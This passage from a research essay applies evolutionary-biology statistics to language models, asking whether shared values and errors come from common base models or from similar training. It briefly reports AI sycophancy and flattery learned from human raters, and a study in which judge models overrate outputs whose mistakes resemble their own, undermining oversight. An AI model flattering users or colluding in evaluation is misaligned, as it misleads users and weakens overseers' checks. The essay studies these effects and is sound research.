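n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group. The result is 8 ÷ 1.8, or about 4.4, so the eight models give only slightly more information than four unrelated ones would. They would count as eight if the correlation were 0 and as four if it were 1.

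Even a weak correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in eight versions of Gemini, using 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.171, but this reduced the effective sample to about 1,716. The study's confidence intervals should therefore have been about 2.3 times as wide, although the direction of the main effects did not change.

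The groups there were prompts rather than lineages. A researcher who tests eight assistants derived from four base models on a million prompts will know the values of those eight very precisely, but will still have only four base models from which to draw conclusions about language models in general.

Relatedness also makes it easier to see what two assistants' separate post-training did, because whatever they inherited from their shared base model cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has only a fifth of the variance of the difference between two unrelated assistants.

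### Independent contrasts

*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) presents a statistical method based on such differences. Felsenstein wrote for biologists who compared traits such as brain size and body size across many species and treated each species as a separate data point.

Felsenstein showed how badly this can go wrong with 40 imaginary species, which formed two groups of 20 close relatives. The two traits evolved independently, yet an ordinary regression found a significant relationship between them (p < 0.05), even though there was none within either group. The groups happened to differ in both traits, so they acted much like two points, which always lie on a straight line. He calculated that the data contained closer to three independent points than 40. Choosing species at random wouldn't have helped, because every species would still have come from one of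 the two groups.

His solution assumes that traits change by Brownian motion, which means that each change is equally likely to be up or down and doesn't depend on earlier changes or on changes in other lineages. Over a branch of length v, the total change follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of s² × v, where s² is the trait's rate of change.

For example, suppose assistants A1 and A2 come from base model A, while B1 and B2 come from base model B. A researcher wants to know whether safety training makes models value honesty more.

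| Assistant | Safety examples (thousands) | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 42 |
| A2 | 14 | 40 |
| B1 | 30 | 70 |
| B2 | 34 | 68 |

An ordinary analysis gives a correlation of 0.96 (p = 0.04), which looks like good evidence. Now suppose that each base model is four units of change from the start of training, and each assistant is one more unit from its base. Felsenstein's method works from the tips of the tree towards the root:

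1. Subtract one neighbouring assistant from the other. A2 had 4,000 more safety examples than A1 and scored 2 points lower. B2 and B1 differ by the same amounts.
2. Divide each difference by the square root of the branch length between the two assistants, which is √(1 + 1). This puts all the differences on the same scale.
3. Replace each pair with an average that gives more weight to the assistant on the shorter branch. The branches here are equal, so the averages are 12,000 examples and a score of 41 for A, and 32,000 and 69 for B.
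4. Lengthen the branch below each average by v₁v₂ ÷ (v₁ + v₂), or 0.5 here, because the average is only an estimate of the base model. Then repeat the steps with A and B. They differ by 20,000 examples and 28 points, and each difference is divided by √(4.5 + 4.5) = 3.

The four assistants give three independent contrasts, and in general n models give n − 1. The correlation across the contrasts is 0.73, with a p-value of 0.27. Only the contrast between the two base models supports the idea that safety training promotes honesty, and those models may differ in many other ways. Both contrasts between assistants that share a base model point in the opposite direction.

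Felsenstein allowed biologists to ignore the tree in one case, when a trait adapts almost instantly to current conditions. For language models, this would require post-training to erase whatever the base model contributed. In the reward-model experiment, training on the same preference data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma but often didn't close it, so researchers can't assume that post-training erases the base model's contribution.

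### Putting the tree into a regression

A more flexible approach keeps the original scores and tells the regression how similar it should expect them to be. Under Brownian motion, the expected covariance between two models is proportional to the length of the branches they share. For the four assistants, this gives a table, V:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
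| B1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

A1 and A2 share four of their five units of history, so their expected correlation is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The regression then estimates its coefficients as:

b = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀV⁻¹y

Here y is the list of honesty scores, and X is a table with the number of safety examples and a column of ones for the intercept. Multiplying by V⁻¹ gives less weight to information repeated across related models. The estimated effect of another thousand safety examples falls from 1.33 points in the ordinary regression to 0.90 in this one. *Independent contrasts and PGLS regression estimators are equivalent* (2012) proves that this regression and independent contrasts always give the same slope under Brownian motion. The regression has the advantage of letting researchers add other explanations, such as model size, or change V.

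Both methods need branch lengths, and it isn't obvious how to measure them for language models. The number of training tokens would be a poor measure if a short round of preference training changes a model's values more than months of pretraining on computer code. Felsenstein defined branch length as the expected amount of change in the trait, which allows lineages to change at different speeds. This flexibility seems necessary for language models, since *LLM DNA* suggests that Qwen and Gemma have changed faster than Llama, at least in their general behaviour.

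When branch lengths are unknown, researchers can use a simpler test that compares pairs of close relatives and ignores the rest of the tree. Felsenstein credits the idea to a student he could not identify. For example, a researcher might find ten base models, each with two assistants that differ in how much safety training they received. If the assistant with more safety training values honesty more in nine of the ten pairs, the two-sided p-value is 0.02. The test uses only the direction of each difference and discards at least half the data.

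Unlike species, language models don't all belong to one tree. The 21 models that Zhu and colleagues tested came from six base models, each trained from scratch, and so formed six separate trees. The regression sets the covariance between models in different trees to zero, as between A and B above. The zero means only that the models share no weights. If they learned from the same web pages, their values may still be correlated, in which case the regression will overstate how much independent evidence they provide.

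### Pagel's lambda

Close relatives may resemble each other less than Brownian motion predicts. In 1999 the biologist Mark Pagel introduced a number, lambda (λ), to measure how much of the expected similarity the data actually show:

expected covariance between two models = λ × length of their shared branches

Each model's variance stays the same. *Trait evolution ancestral states* (2019) illustrates this with three species, two of which share a branch of length d. The covariance between those two changes from d to λd, while their covariance with the third species remains zero.

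With λ = 1, the trait follows the tree exactly as Brownian motion predicts. With λ = 0, relatives are no more alike than unrelated models. For the eight assistants in four pairs, the correlation within pairs and the effective sample size would be:

| λ | Correlation within pairs | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 |

Researchers usually choose the λ that makes the observed scores most probable, and they can do this separately for each value to estimate its phylogenetic signal. For example, if honesty had a λ near 1 and a preference for formal language had a λ near 0, that would suggest that post-training changes formality more easily than honesty.

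Related models often share a developer as well as a base model, so a high λ doesn't prove that they inherited a value. A high λ also doesn't mean that the value is hard to change, because a trait that drifts freely under Brownian motion still has a λ of 1. A low λ could mean that post-training overwrote the inherited value, but a noisy test would also lower λ. Estimates tend to cluster near 0 and 1 whatever the true figure is, so a λ from a handful of lineages deserves little confidence.

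### Pull towards an optimum

Brownian motion is an odd description of post-training, which developers design to push models in a particular direction. Felsenstein had similar doubts about applying it to animals, because selection can persist for a long time and the same weather or predators can change many lineages in the same way.

Biologists often use another model, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which adds a pull towards an optimum, θ. A trait that starts at x₀ has an expected value after time t of:

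θ + (x₀ − θ) × e^(−αt)

The strength of the pull is α, and if it is zero, the process becomes Brownian motion. Suppose that two base models score 30 and 70 for honesty and that post-training pulls both towards 80. The expected gap between them halves at regular intervals, from 40 points to 20, then 10, then 5. Random changes would make the actual gap differ from these values.

Under Brownian motion, unrelated models drift further apart on average the longer they train. With a shared optimum, the spread between models settles at a roughly constant level, and the resemblance between relatives fades as the pull towards that optimum erases what they inherited. If each developer trains towards its own optimum, models may instead cluster by developer, even if they have different base models.

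Finished language models may not contain enough information to tell these processes apart. Brownian motion and a pull towards an optimum fit one standard set of mammal body sizes almost equally well. Adding optima can also produce a misleadingly good fit. In 2024 the biologist David Grossnickle and colleagues simulated diverging lineages and found that statistical models assigning them to the same optimum often fitted better than simpler ones.

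Even a correct optimum wouldn't show whether the pull came from similar rewards, shared ratings or a shared teacher.

### When every model has the same value

All these methods work only when models differ. If eight assistants all score 90 for honesty, every contrast is zero and every λ from 0 to 1 fits the data perfectly, so the researcher cannot estimate phylogenetic signal. This is a problem because the values that every model shares are among those people most want to explain.

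A finer test may reveal some variation, since models that all rank honesty first might still differ in how much kindness they would give up for it. If the models' values are identical, only the base models' scores can show whether post-training made them alike.

The same problem can arise when scores do vary. *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* (Speed and Arbuckle, 2016) reviews several measures that detect similar traits in distant relatives. Some can't distinguish convergence from stasis, in which two lineages stay alike because neither has changed much. Speed and Arbuckle therefore recommend checking ancestral states as well as any single index.

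Biologists usually have to estimate ancestral states from living species, and these estimates can hide the changes biologists are looking for. If two assistants from one base model score 78 and 82, the Brownian estimate for the base is 80. But the base might have scored 40, and both companies' post-training might have raised the score by about the same amount. Felsenstein noted a similar problem with parsimony, which replaces two parallel changes in sister lineages with one change in their ancestor.

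Researchers who study language models can often test the ancestor instead. Developers have published many base models, and some have published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In the earlier example, suppose base model A scored 46 for honesty and base model B scored 74. All four assistants then scored lower than their bases, by 4, 6, 4 and 6 points, even though the original correlation of 0.96 suggested that safety training promotes honesty. Under Brownian motion, changes along separate branches are independent, so knowing the ancestors also gives researchers four independent changes instead of three contrasts.

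These records have gaps. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models, including base versions of OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but they had only the versions of Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large trained to follow instructions. Companies with closed models seldom give outsiders access to a base model.

A base model can also be hard to compare with an assistant, because it may not answer questions in the expected way. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities that both models give to the same text. Song and colleagues did this for grammar, using pairs of sentences in which only one was correct, and also asked the models directly which sentence was better. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a researcher measured honesty from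 probabilities in a base model and from direct questions in the assistant trained from it, a difference between the methods could look like a change in values.

### How much of the gap has closed?

Once researchers have scores for both ancestors and descendants, they can measure convergence directly. Stayton (2015), in *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution*, proposed a measure called C₁:

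C₁ = 1 − D(tip) ÷ D(max)

D(tip) is the distance between the two descendants, and D(max) is the largest distance between the two lineages at any point in their history. C₁ is therefore the share of D(max) that later evolution closed.

Suppose two base models score 30 and 70 for honesty, and their assistants score 48 and 52. The largest gap was 40 points and the final gap is 4, so C₁ is 1 − 4 ÷ 40 = 0.9. If the base models had already scored 48 and 52 and post-training left them there, the assistants would be just as similar but would not have converged, and C₁ would be 1 − 4 ÷ 4 = 0.

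Stayton intended C₁ to measure a pattern without assuming a cause, so a high score isn't evidence of independent convergence by itself.

The original formula also has a flaw, which Grossnickle and colleagues identified. D(max) can compare an early point in one lineage with a late point in the other. Suppose two base models score 10 and 12, and their assistants score 60 and 70. The gap has grown from 2 points to 10, so the lineages have diverged. But the largest distance between any two points is 60, from the first base model to the second assistant. C₁ is then 1 − 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, which wrongly indicates strong convergence. Both lineages moved a long way in the same direction, which increased D(max) and therefore raised C₁.

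Grossnickle and colleagues' revised measure compares the lineages only at matching points in time and leaves the descendants out of D(max). For language models, the natural equivalent is to compare base with base and assistant with assistant. The example then gives 1 − 10 ÷ 2 = −4, and the negative result correctly shows divergence. Brightly and Stayton's *Analysis of Convergent Evolution*, a free software package, calculates both versions of the measure. It also accepts user-supplied ancestral values, so a researcher could enter base models' measured scores.

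The revised measure also has limits. Grossnickle and colleagues found that every measure of convergence they tested was more likely to report strong convergence for species with extreme traits. Scores with a maximum could make this worse for language models. If two base models choose the honest answer 50% and 90% of the time, and the assistants trained from them do so 97% and 99% of the time, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 2, and C₁ is 0.95. But the second model had little room to rise above 90%. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the gap shrinks only from 2.20 to 1.12, and C₁ is 0.49. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

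A high C₁ can also arise by chance. *Testing the occurrence of convergence in the craniomandibular shape evolution*, a study of carnivores' skulls and jaws, describes the usual check, which is to simulate Brownian motion on the same tree many times and count how often the simulated C₁ exceeds the real one. Suppose post-training changes each model's honesty score at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Two models that start 40 points apart will finish within 4 points of each other about 4% of the time.

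Studies often measure many values at once, so even an unlikely result can occur several times. If a researcher tested 265 values and every one started with a gap of 40 points, about 11 would appear to converge this strongly by chance. Speed and Arbuckle similarly warn that the more animal traits biologists measure, the more likely they are to find convergence in some of them.

### Pairs of models are not independent

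Studies of similarity usually compare models two at a time, which creates another version of Galton's problem. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models, and every model appears in many pairs.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared how Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 represented the world's writing systems. The correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across the six pairs, with every p-value below 0.002. The study describes the four model families as independent, but low p-values can't show that the families are independent.

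The six correlations also constrain one another. If model X has a correlation of 0.9 with Y, and Y has a correlation of 0.9 with Z, then X and Z must have a correlation of at least 0.9² − (1 − 0.9²), or 0.62. The agreement between X and Z therefore partly follows from the other two correlations.

Tieman and Markou dealt with this overlap in a study of shared mistakes. Their 38 models formed 703 pairs, and each model appeared in 37 of them, so one unusual model could affect 37 results. To calculate confidence intervals, they drew 2,000 random samples of the models, with some models repeated and others left out, and reran the analysis on each sample. Sampling pairs instead of models would have treated the pairs as independent observations and made the intervals too narrow.

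When comparing values, even resampling models may not fully account for shared ancestry. Twelve assistants, four from each of three base models, form 66 pairs. Of these, 48 combine different base models, but they cover only three distinct pairings of base models. Resampling whole lineages would reflect this better, although no method can produce a reliable interval from only three.

Tieman and Markou also separated what is typical of each model from what is particular to a pair:

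similarity of i and j = overall average + effect of i + effect of j + remainder for the pair

A model with very conventional values will agree fairly well with almost every other model, so its usual level of agreement will be high. Shared ancestry should appear mainly as agreement between two models beyond what their usual levels would predict.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) measures shared errors among 18 models from six families, adjusting for how attractive each wrong answer was. The equivalent for values would be to give less weight to questions that nearly all models answer alike, such as whether it is wrong to poison a neighbour.

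### A procedure for value profiles

A search for studies applying phylogenetic methods to language models' traits found none that analysed values, though it didn't focus on values and may have missed one. The closest work, by Yax and colleagues and in *LLM DNA*, concerns family trees and general behaviour. Most of the tools needed to study values this way already exist, and researchers could combine them as follows.

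Researchers would start by giving every assistant and its base model the same test, with several wordings of each question. Each value should get a score rather than a yes or no because, as Speed and Arbuckle point out, researchers can't measure the strength of convergence in a single yes-or-no trait. Comparing scores from two halves of the questions would show how noisy the test is.

Next, researchers would use weights and public records to establish which models share ancestors. Inferring ancestry from the models' answers would make the argument circular. Company names aren't reliable either, since Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Mistral AI's Miqu-70B shares weights with Meta's Llama 2 70B. If the records leave more than one family tree plausible, researchers should repeat the analysis for each.

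They would also need to record other connections. For each pair of models, this means noting any shared pretraining text, preference data, written principles or teacher. Researchers could then give each kind of connection its own table, like V, and estimate how much each contributes:

total covariance = a × shared weights + b × shared sources + c × output transfer + d × independent variation

These connections tend to occur together. If all assistants from one base model were also trained on the same preference data, no statistical method can separate their effects. The most useful models are therefore those that break this pattern, such as assistants that one developer trained from different bases on the same data.

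With this information, researchers could fit competing accounts of how each value changed. The main ones make different predictions:

| Account | Relatives after post-training | Gap between unrelated models during post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian change from the base model | Still alike | Widens on average |
| Pull towards one shared optimum | Less and less distinct from unrelated models | Closes if it was large |
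| Pull towards each developer's own optimum | Alike if their developers have similar aims | May close or widen, depending on the developers |

A more complicated account almost always fits better, so researchers should penalise extra optima and test whether the fitted account predicts the values of a lineage they left out. They should also simulate data from each account on the real tree. If the analysis often picks the wrong account for the simulated data, there are too few lineages to trust its results on real data. To measure the uncertainty of the final estimates, researchers would resample whole lineages rather than pairs, where they have enough lineages.

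The last step is to test the best-supported explanation by retraining models, a kind of test few biologists can run. Speed and Arbuckle describe experiments in which separate populations of microbes adapt to the same new food. In one, the populations evolved similar growth, but often through different genetic changes. Such experiments would take far too long with most animals, but researchers can post-train a base model again whenever they have its weights and enough computing power.

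Suppose the analysis suggests that a type of post-training pulls honesty scores towards 80 and closes 90% of the gap. A new base model that scores 20 should finish at about 74, whereas Brownian motion predicts an average final score of 20. Researchers could train several copies with different random settings to measure how much the outcome varies by chance, then repeat the experiment with other base models. If the new models stayed close to their starting scores, the apparent optimum was probably an accident of the original sample. If they finished near 74, researchers could replace the preference data or the teacher to find what causes the pull.

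## What agreement between related and unrelated models can show

Agreement between unrelated models is usually stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between related ones, and a better reason to expect the same trait in the next model someone builds. Developers who dislike a shared trait also need to know whether the models inherited it or acquired it separately, so they can decide whether to replace the base model or change the training.

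### Five witnesses or one

Suppose that a factual question has a yes-or-no answer, and that yes and no seem equally likely. A model that is right about such questions 70% of the time answers yes. It would say yes 70% of the time if that were correct and 30% of the time if it weren't, so its answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. If five such models make their errors independently and all answer yes, they multiply the odds by:

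(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69

If five models are each right 70% of the time, make independent errors and all answer yes, the probability of yes rises from 50% to 98.6%. Five copies of one model that always give the same answer multiply the odds by only 2.3, which makes the probability 70%, and another hundred copies wouldn't change it.

Most groups of models fall somewhere between these cases, but even a little dependence can make agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose that on 10% of questions all five models repeat the same web page, which is also right 70% of the time, and that they err independently on the rest. The probability that all five say yes is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.221, if yes is correct. If no is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.032. A unanimous yes therefore multiplies the odds that yes is correct by about 7, compared with 69 if the models always erred independently.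 Five independent mistakes are so rare that the web page accounts for over 90% of the cases in which all five models are wrong.

The calculation depends on how often each model is right, which researchers can measure with questions whose answers they know. They have no such answers for questions like whether honesty should outweigh loyalty. Agreement about values therefore supports their correctness only if we also assume that training tends to lead models towards correct values. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept that ten lineages came to value honesty independently and conclude only that training favours honesty. If training rewarded flattery, ten lineages might learn to flatter, but their agreement wouldn't show that flattery is good.

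### Expecting the trait in a new lineage

Predicting the next model's traits doesn't require that premise. Suppose a researcher has no idea how often training produces a certain value, and treats every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If one lineage has the value, the probability that the next one will is 2/3, or about 67%. If ten independent lineages all have it, the probability is 11/12, or about 92%. Twenty assistants that inherited the value from one base model count as one lineage, so the probability is still about 67%, compared with about 95% for twenty independent lineages.

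This works only if the new lineage resembles the old ones in the relevant ways, and philosophers of biology have examined when it is safe to assume this. Gould's claim that a replay of life's history would turn out very differently is hard to test because biologists have only one history to study. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that convergences can substitute for these replays under the right conditions. In a natural experiment, researchers can't set the conditions, so they choose cases that already differ in some respects and match in others. If lineages with very different starting points evolve the same trait, the trait probably doesn't depend on any one of them.

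Many well-known examples fail this test. *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same forms, each suited to a particular habitat, and some biologists and philosophers have treated this as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that the lizards all began with much the same way of developing, so their shared development, as well as the similar habitats, could explain the repeated forms. They call such cases "Gouldian repetition" when the shared developmental machinery could easily have been different, because Gould's view predicts them too. They reserve "true convergence" for the rest.

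The number of repetitions is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but only in a world that already had ants and other arthropods. Powell and Mariscal consider this weaker evidence about other possible histories of life than a few convergences that follow from physics, such as streamlined bodies in water. They regard distance on the evolutionary tree as a useful but rough measure of independence. It fails when distant relatives have kept the same ancestral genes, as squid and vertebrates have kept *Pax6*.

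Assistants fine-tuned from one base model are like the lizards, since each company's post-training modifies the same inherited weights. Agreement among transformers pretrained separately on web text would be good evidence about the next such model, but much weaker evidence about, say, a model that learned mainly from simulated environments.

Adrian Currie's *Comparative Thinking in Biology* explains why separate evolution of a trait from a shared starting point supports a narrower conclusion. Cats have a gap between their front teeth and their molars that gives them room to clamp a victim's throat. Biologists would learn something about cats if several kinds had evolved the gap separately from a gapless ancestor, and something about how the gap relates to that way of killing if a marsupial had evolved it too. Marsupial predators have evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, but no known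 marsupial has evolved a cat-like one, perhaps because marsupial molars emerge one at a time on each side of the jaw, or because newborn marsupials need strong jaws early in life. A pressure that reliably produces a trait in one group may therefore fail to produce it in another.

Currie's *Convergence as Evidence* (2013) argues that convergences are central to confirming explanations based on adaptation, and analyses how biologists can project a match between trait and environment from one lineage to another. But *Comparative Thinking in Biology* warns that such projections carry over only the trait in question. It cites the philosopher Paul Griffiths's point that similarities due to shared function tend to disappear on closer inspection. By the same reasoning, if several model lineages came to value honesty under similar training, a new lineage trained that way might too, but the lineages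 could still differ on when a white lie is acceptable.

Some cases may be impossible to sort neatly. Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, argues that two attempts to draw a sharp line between convergence and parallelism fail. Pearce nevertheless defends a clarified version of Gould's approach, which separates the underlying developmental mechanisms from the trait they produce and allows for borderline cases. For language models, this suggests asking how much starting material two lineages share, and how much the trait depends on it, before deciding how far to generalise.

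### Changing the ancestor or the training

Suppose that assistants from three companies all flatter their users. If they inherited the habit from one base model, the companies might avoid it by building their next assistants on a different base. But if the assistants learned it because human raters reward flattery, the new ones would probably learn it too, and the companies would have spent a lot of money replacing a base model that wasn't the cause. Similarly, customers who switch to another company's assistant may avoid an inherited fault, but are less likely to avoid one that similar training produces.

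Correcting a base model can improve every assistant later built from it, but it doesn't change existing assistants, which have their own copies of the old weights. Homology and convergence can also both contribute to the same trait, as in the experiments with Llama and Gemma reward models. A developer could therefore try the existing post-training on a different base model before paying to pretrain a new one.

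### Shared wrong answers

The odds of 69 depend on the assumption that models err independently. Researchers can test this assumption by examining questions that two models both get wrong. Agreement on correct answers is only weak evidence about independence, because any two competent models will often both be right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* applies this test to two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. It measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

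| Collection | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options, and whether one is wrong doesn't depend on whether the other is. They are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they choose among the wrong options at random, they give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions, so an answer they agree on is correct 94% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the figure falls to 90%. It would fall further if they also tended to be wrong on the same questions.

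A regression analysis compared the effects of developer and accuracy. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company, 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, and about 5 points higher for the same increase in accuracy. A shared developer therefore helps predict shared errors, but it can matter less than how accurate the models are.

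Model names don't always reveal which models may be related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of all questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those shared errors. Two Llama models with a known connection agreed on 97% of theirs. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between text-unicorn and Palmyra. The match strongly suggests some hidden connection, though the answers alone can't show what it was.

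Even a large group of models can all give the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 difficult questions, and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied widely, and on some questions it included all 37 models. Agreement among 37 independent witnesses like those in the earlier example would have multiplied the odds in favor of their answer by about 41 trillion.

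### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. It is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

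To measure observed agreement, researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add the results for each question, and average over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that have the same average probabilities of being right as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For two models that each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² ÷ 3, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.25.

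Goel and colleagues divided 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They used only pairs from different developers, so that one company's continued training of its own models wouldn't inflate the results. Similarity still rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and preliminary comparisons suggested that switching from transformers to the Mamba architecture might not be enough to make models' errors more varied.

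Models from different developers may still be dependent, but a positive CAPA doesn't prove that they are. The chance calculation assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, but a misleading question may lead independent models to the same wrong answer. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

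This similarity matters when one model checks another, whatever its cause, because a judge is likely to miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models tended to be more similar to the judges, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

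### Measuring diversity by compression

If names don't reveal which models will fail together, perhaps their ordinary writing does. Tieman and Markou tested this with file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two answers contain similar patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. The distance between answers x and y is:

distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

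C is the length after compression, and xy is the two answers joined end to end. If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the joined text to 700, the distance is (700 − 400) ÷ 500 = 0.6. If the answers had more in common and the joined text compressed to 550 bytes, the distance would be 0.3.

This distance also depends on the answers' length and which characters they contain, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in every answer, which keeps its length and characters but destroys the order. They used the shuffled versions to predict a distance for each pair of models, then subtracted it from the real distance. The remainder is positive if two models' answers differ more in their ordering than their length and characters would suggest. The correction was necessary because a greater uncorrected distance was weakly associated with more shared errors.

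The researchers used answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests from the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested whether the compression score predicted shared errors on ten separate sets of benchmark questions. They measured shared error as how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, adjusted for chance. They estimated chance partly from the other 36 models, to account for wrong answers that models in general tend to give.

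The average partial correlation, which measures the relationship that remains when other factors are held constant, was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, meaning that models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer errors. The relationship is modest, accounting for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank on shared errors.

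The result also depends on what the analysis holds constant:

| Factors held constant | Average correlation with shared errors |
|---|---|
| None | −0.269 |
| Difference between the two models' accuracy | −0.053 |
| Difference in accuracy and average accuracy | −0.148 |
| Both of these and difference in meaning | −0.216 |

Accuracy needs to be included because it is related both to how models write and to how often they fail together. The last row tests whether the compression score adds anything to a comparison of what the answers mean. The two measures are hard to separate because their rank correlation was 0.79. When Tieman and Markou measured meaning with two stronger embedding models, the estimate shrank to −0.128 and −0.106. The direction of the relationship therefore seems more reliable than the exact figure of −0.216.

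The researchers also removed each model's typical level from the compression scores and the shared errors, leaving only what was particular to each pair. The correlation was then between −0.248 and −0.279, whichever of the three embedding models was used. This makes the direction more convincing, because traits of individual models, such as a habit of writing long answers, can't explain the result.

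Choosing models by compression score had a small practical benefit. Tieman and Markou picked the 200 groups with the most varied writing from all 501,942 possible groups of five models, and had each group decide by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, and slightly more correct answers (72.4 compared with 71.6).

PhyloLM predicted shared errors much less well on the 30 models that the researchers could still access. The compression score, adjusted to remove each model's typical level, had a correlation of −0.270 with shared errors when PhyloLM's distance was held constant. PhyloLM's distance had a correlation of only −0.023 when the adjusted score was held constant, and the confidence interval included zero. Giving PhyloLM the 100 ordinary requests instead of its usual maths prompts didn't change the conclusion.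 However, PhyloLM was again at a disadvantage because it had to work through chat interfaces.

The comparison also doesn't show that compression is a better guide to ancestry. Tieman and Markou tested their score against shared errors, not known family trees, whereas Yax and colleagues designed PhyloLM to detect descent.

The models Tieman and Markou studied came from 20 providers, yet their answers to the same requests were mostly close in meaning. The researchers suspect this is due to similar training data, architectures and training methods, and possibly distillation. Model names can also be misleading. One model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was built from Meta's Llama weights and trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

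Two models from different developers, or with different family names, are not necessarily independent. Someone who wants a second opinion on a factual question can test models on similar questions with known answers and choose ones that make different mistakes. This test doesn't work for values, so anyone who wants to treat agreement about them as independent has to find out where the models' weights, training data and teachers came from.
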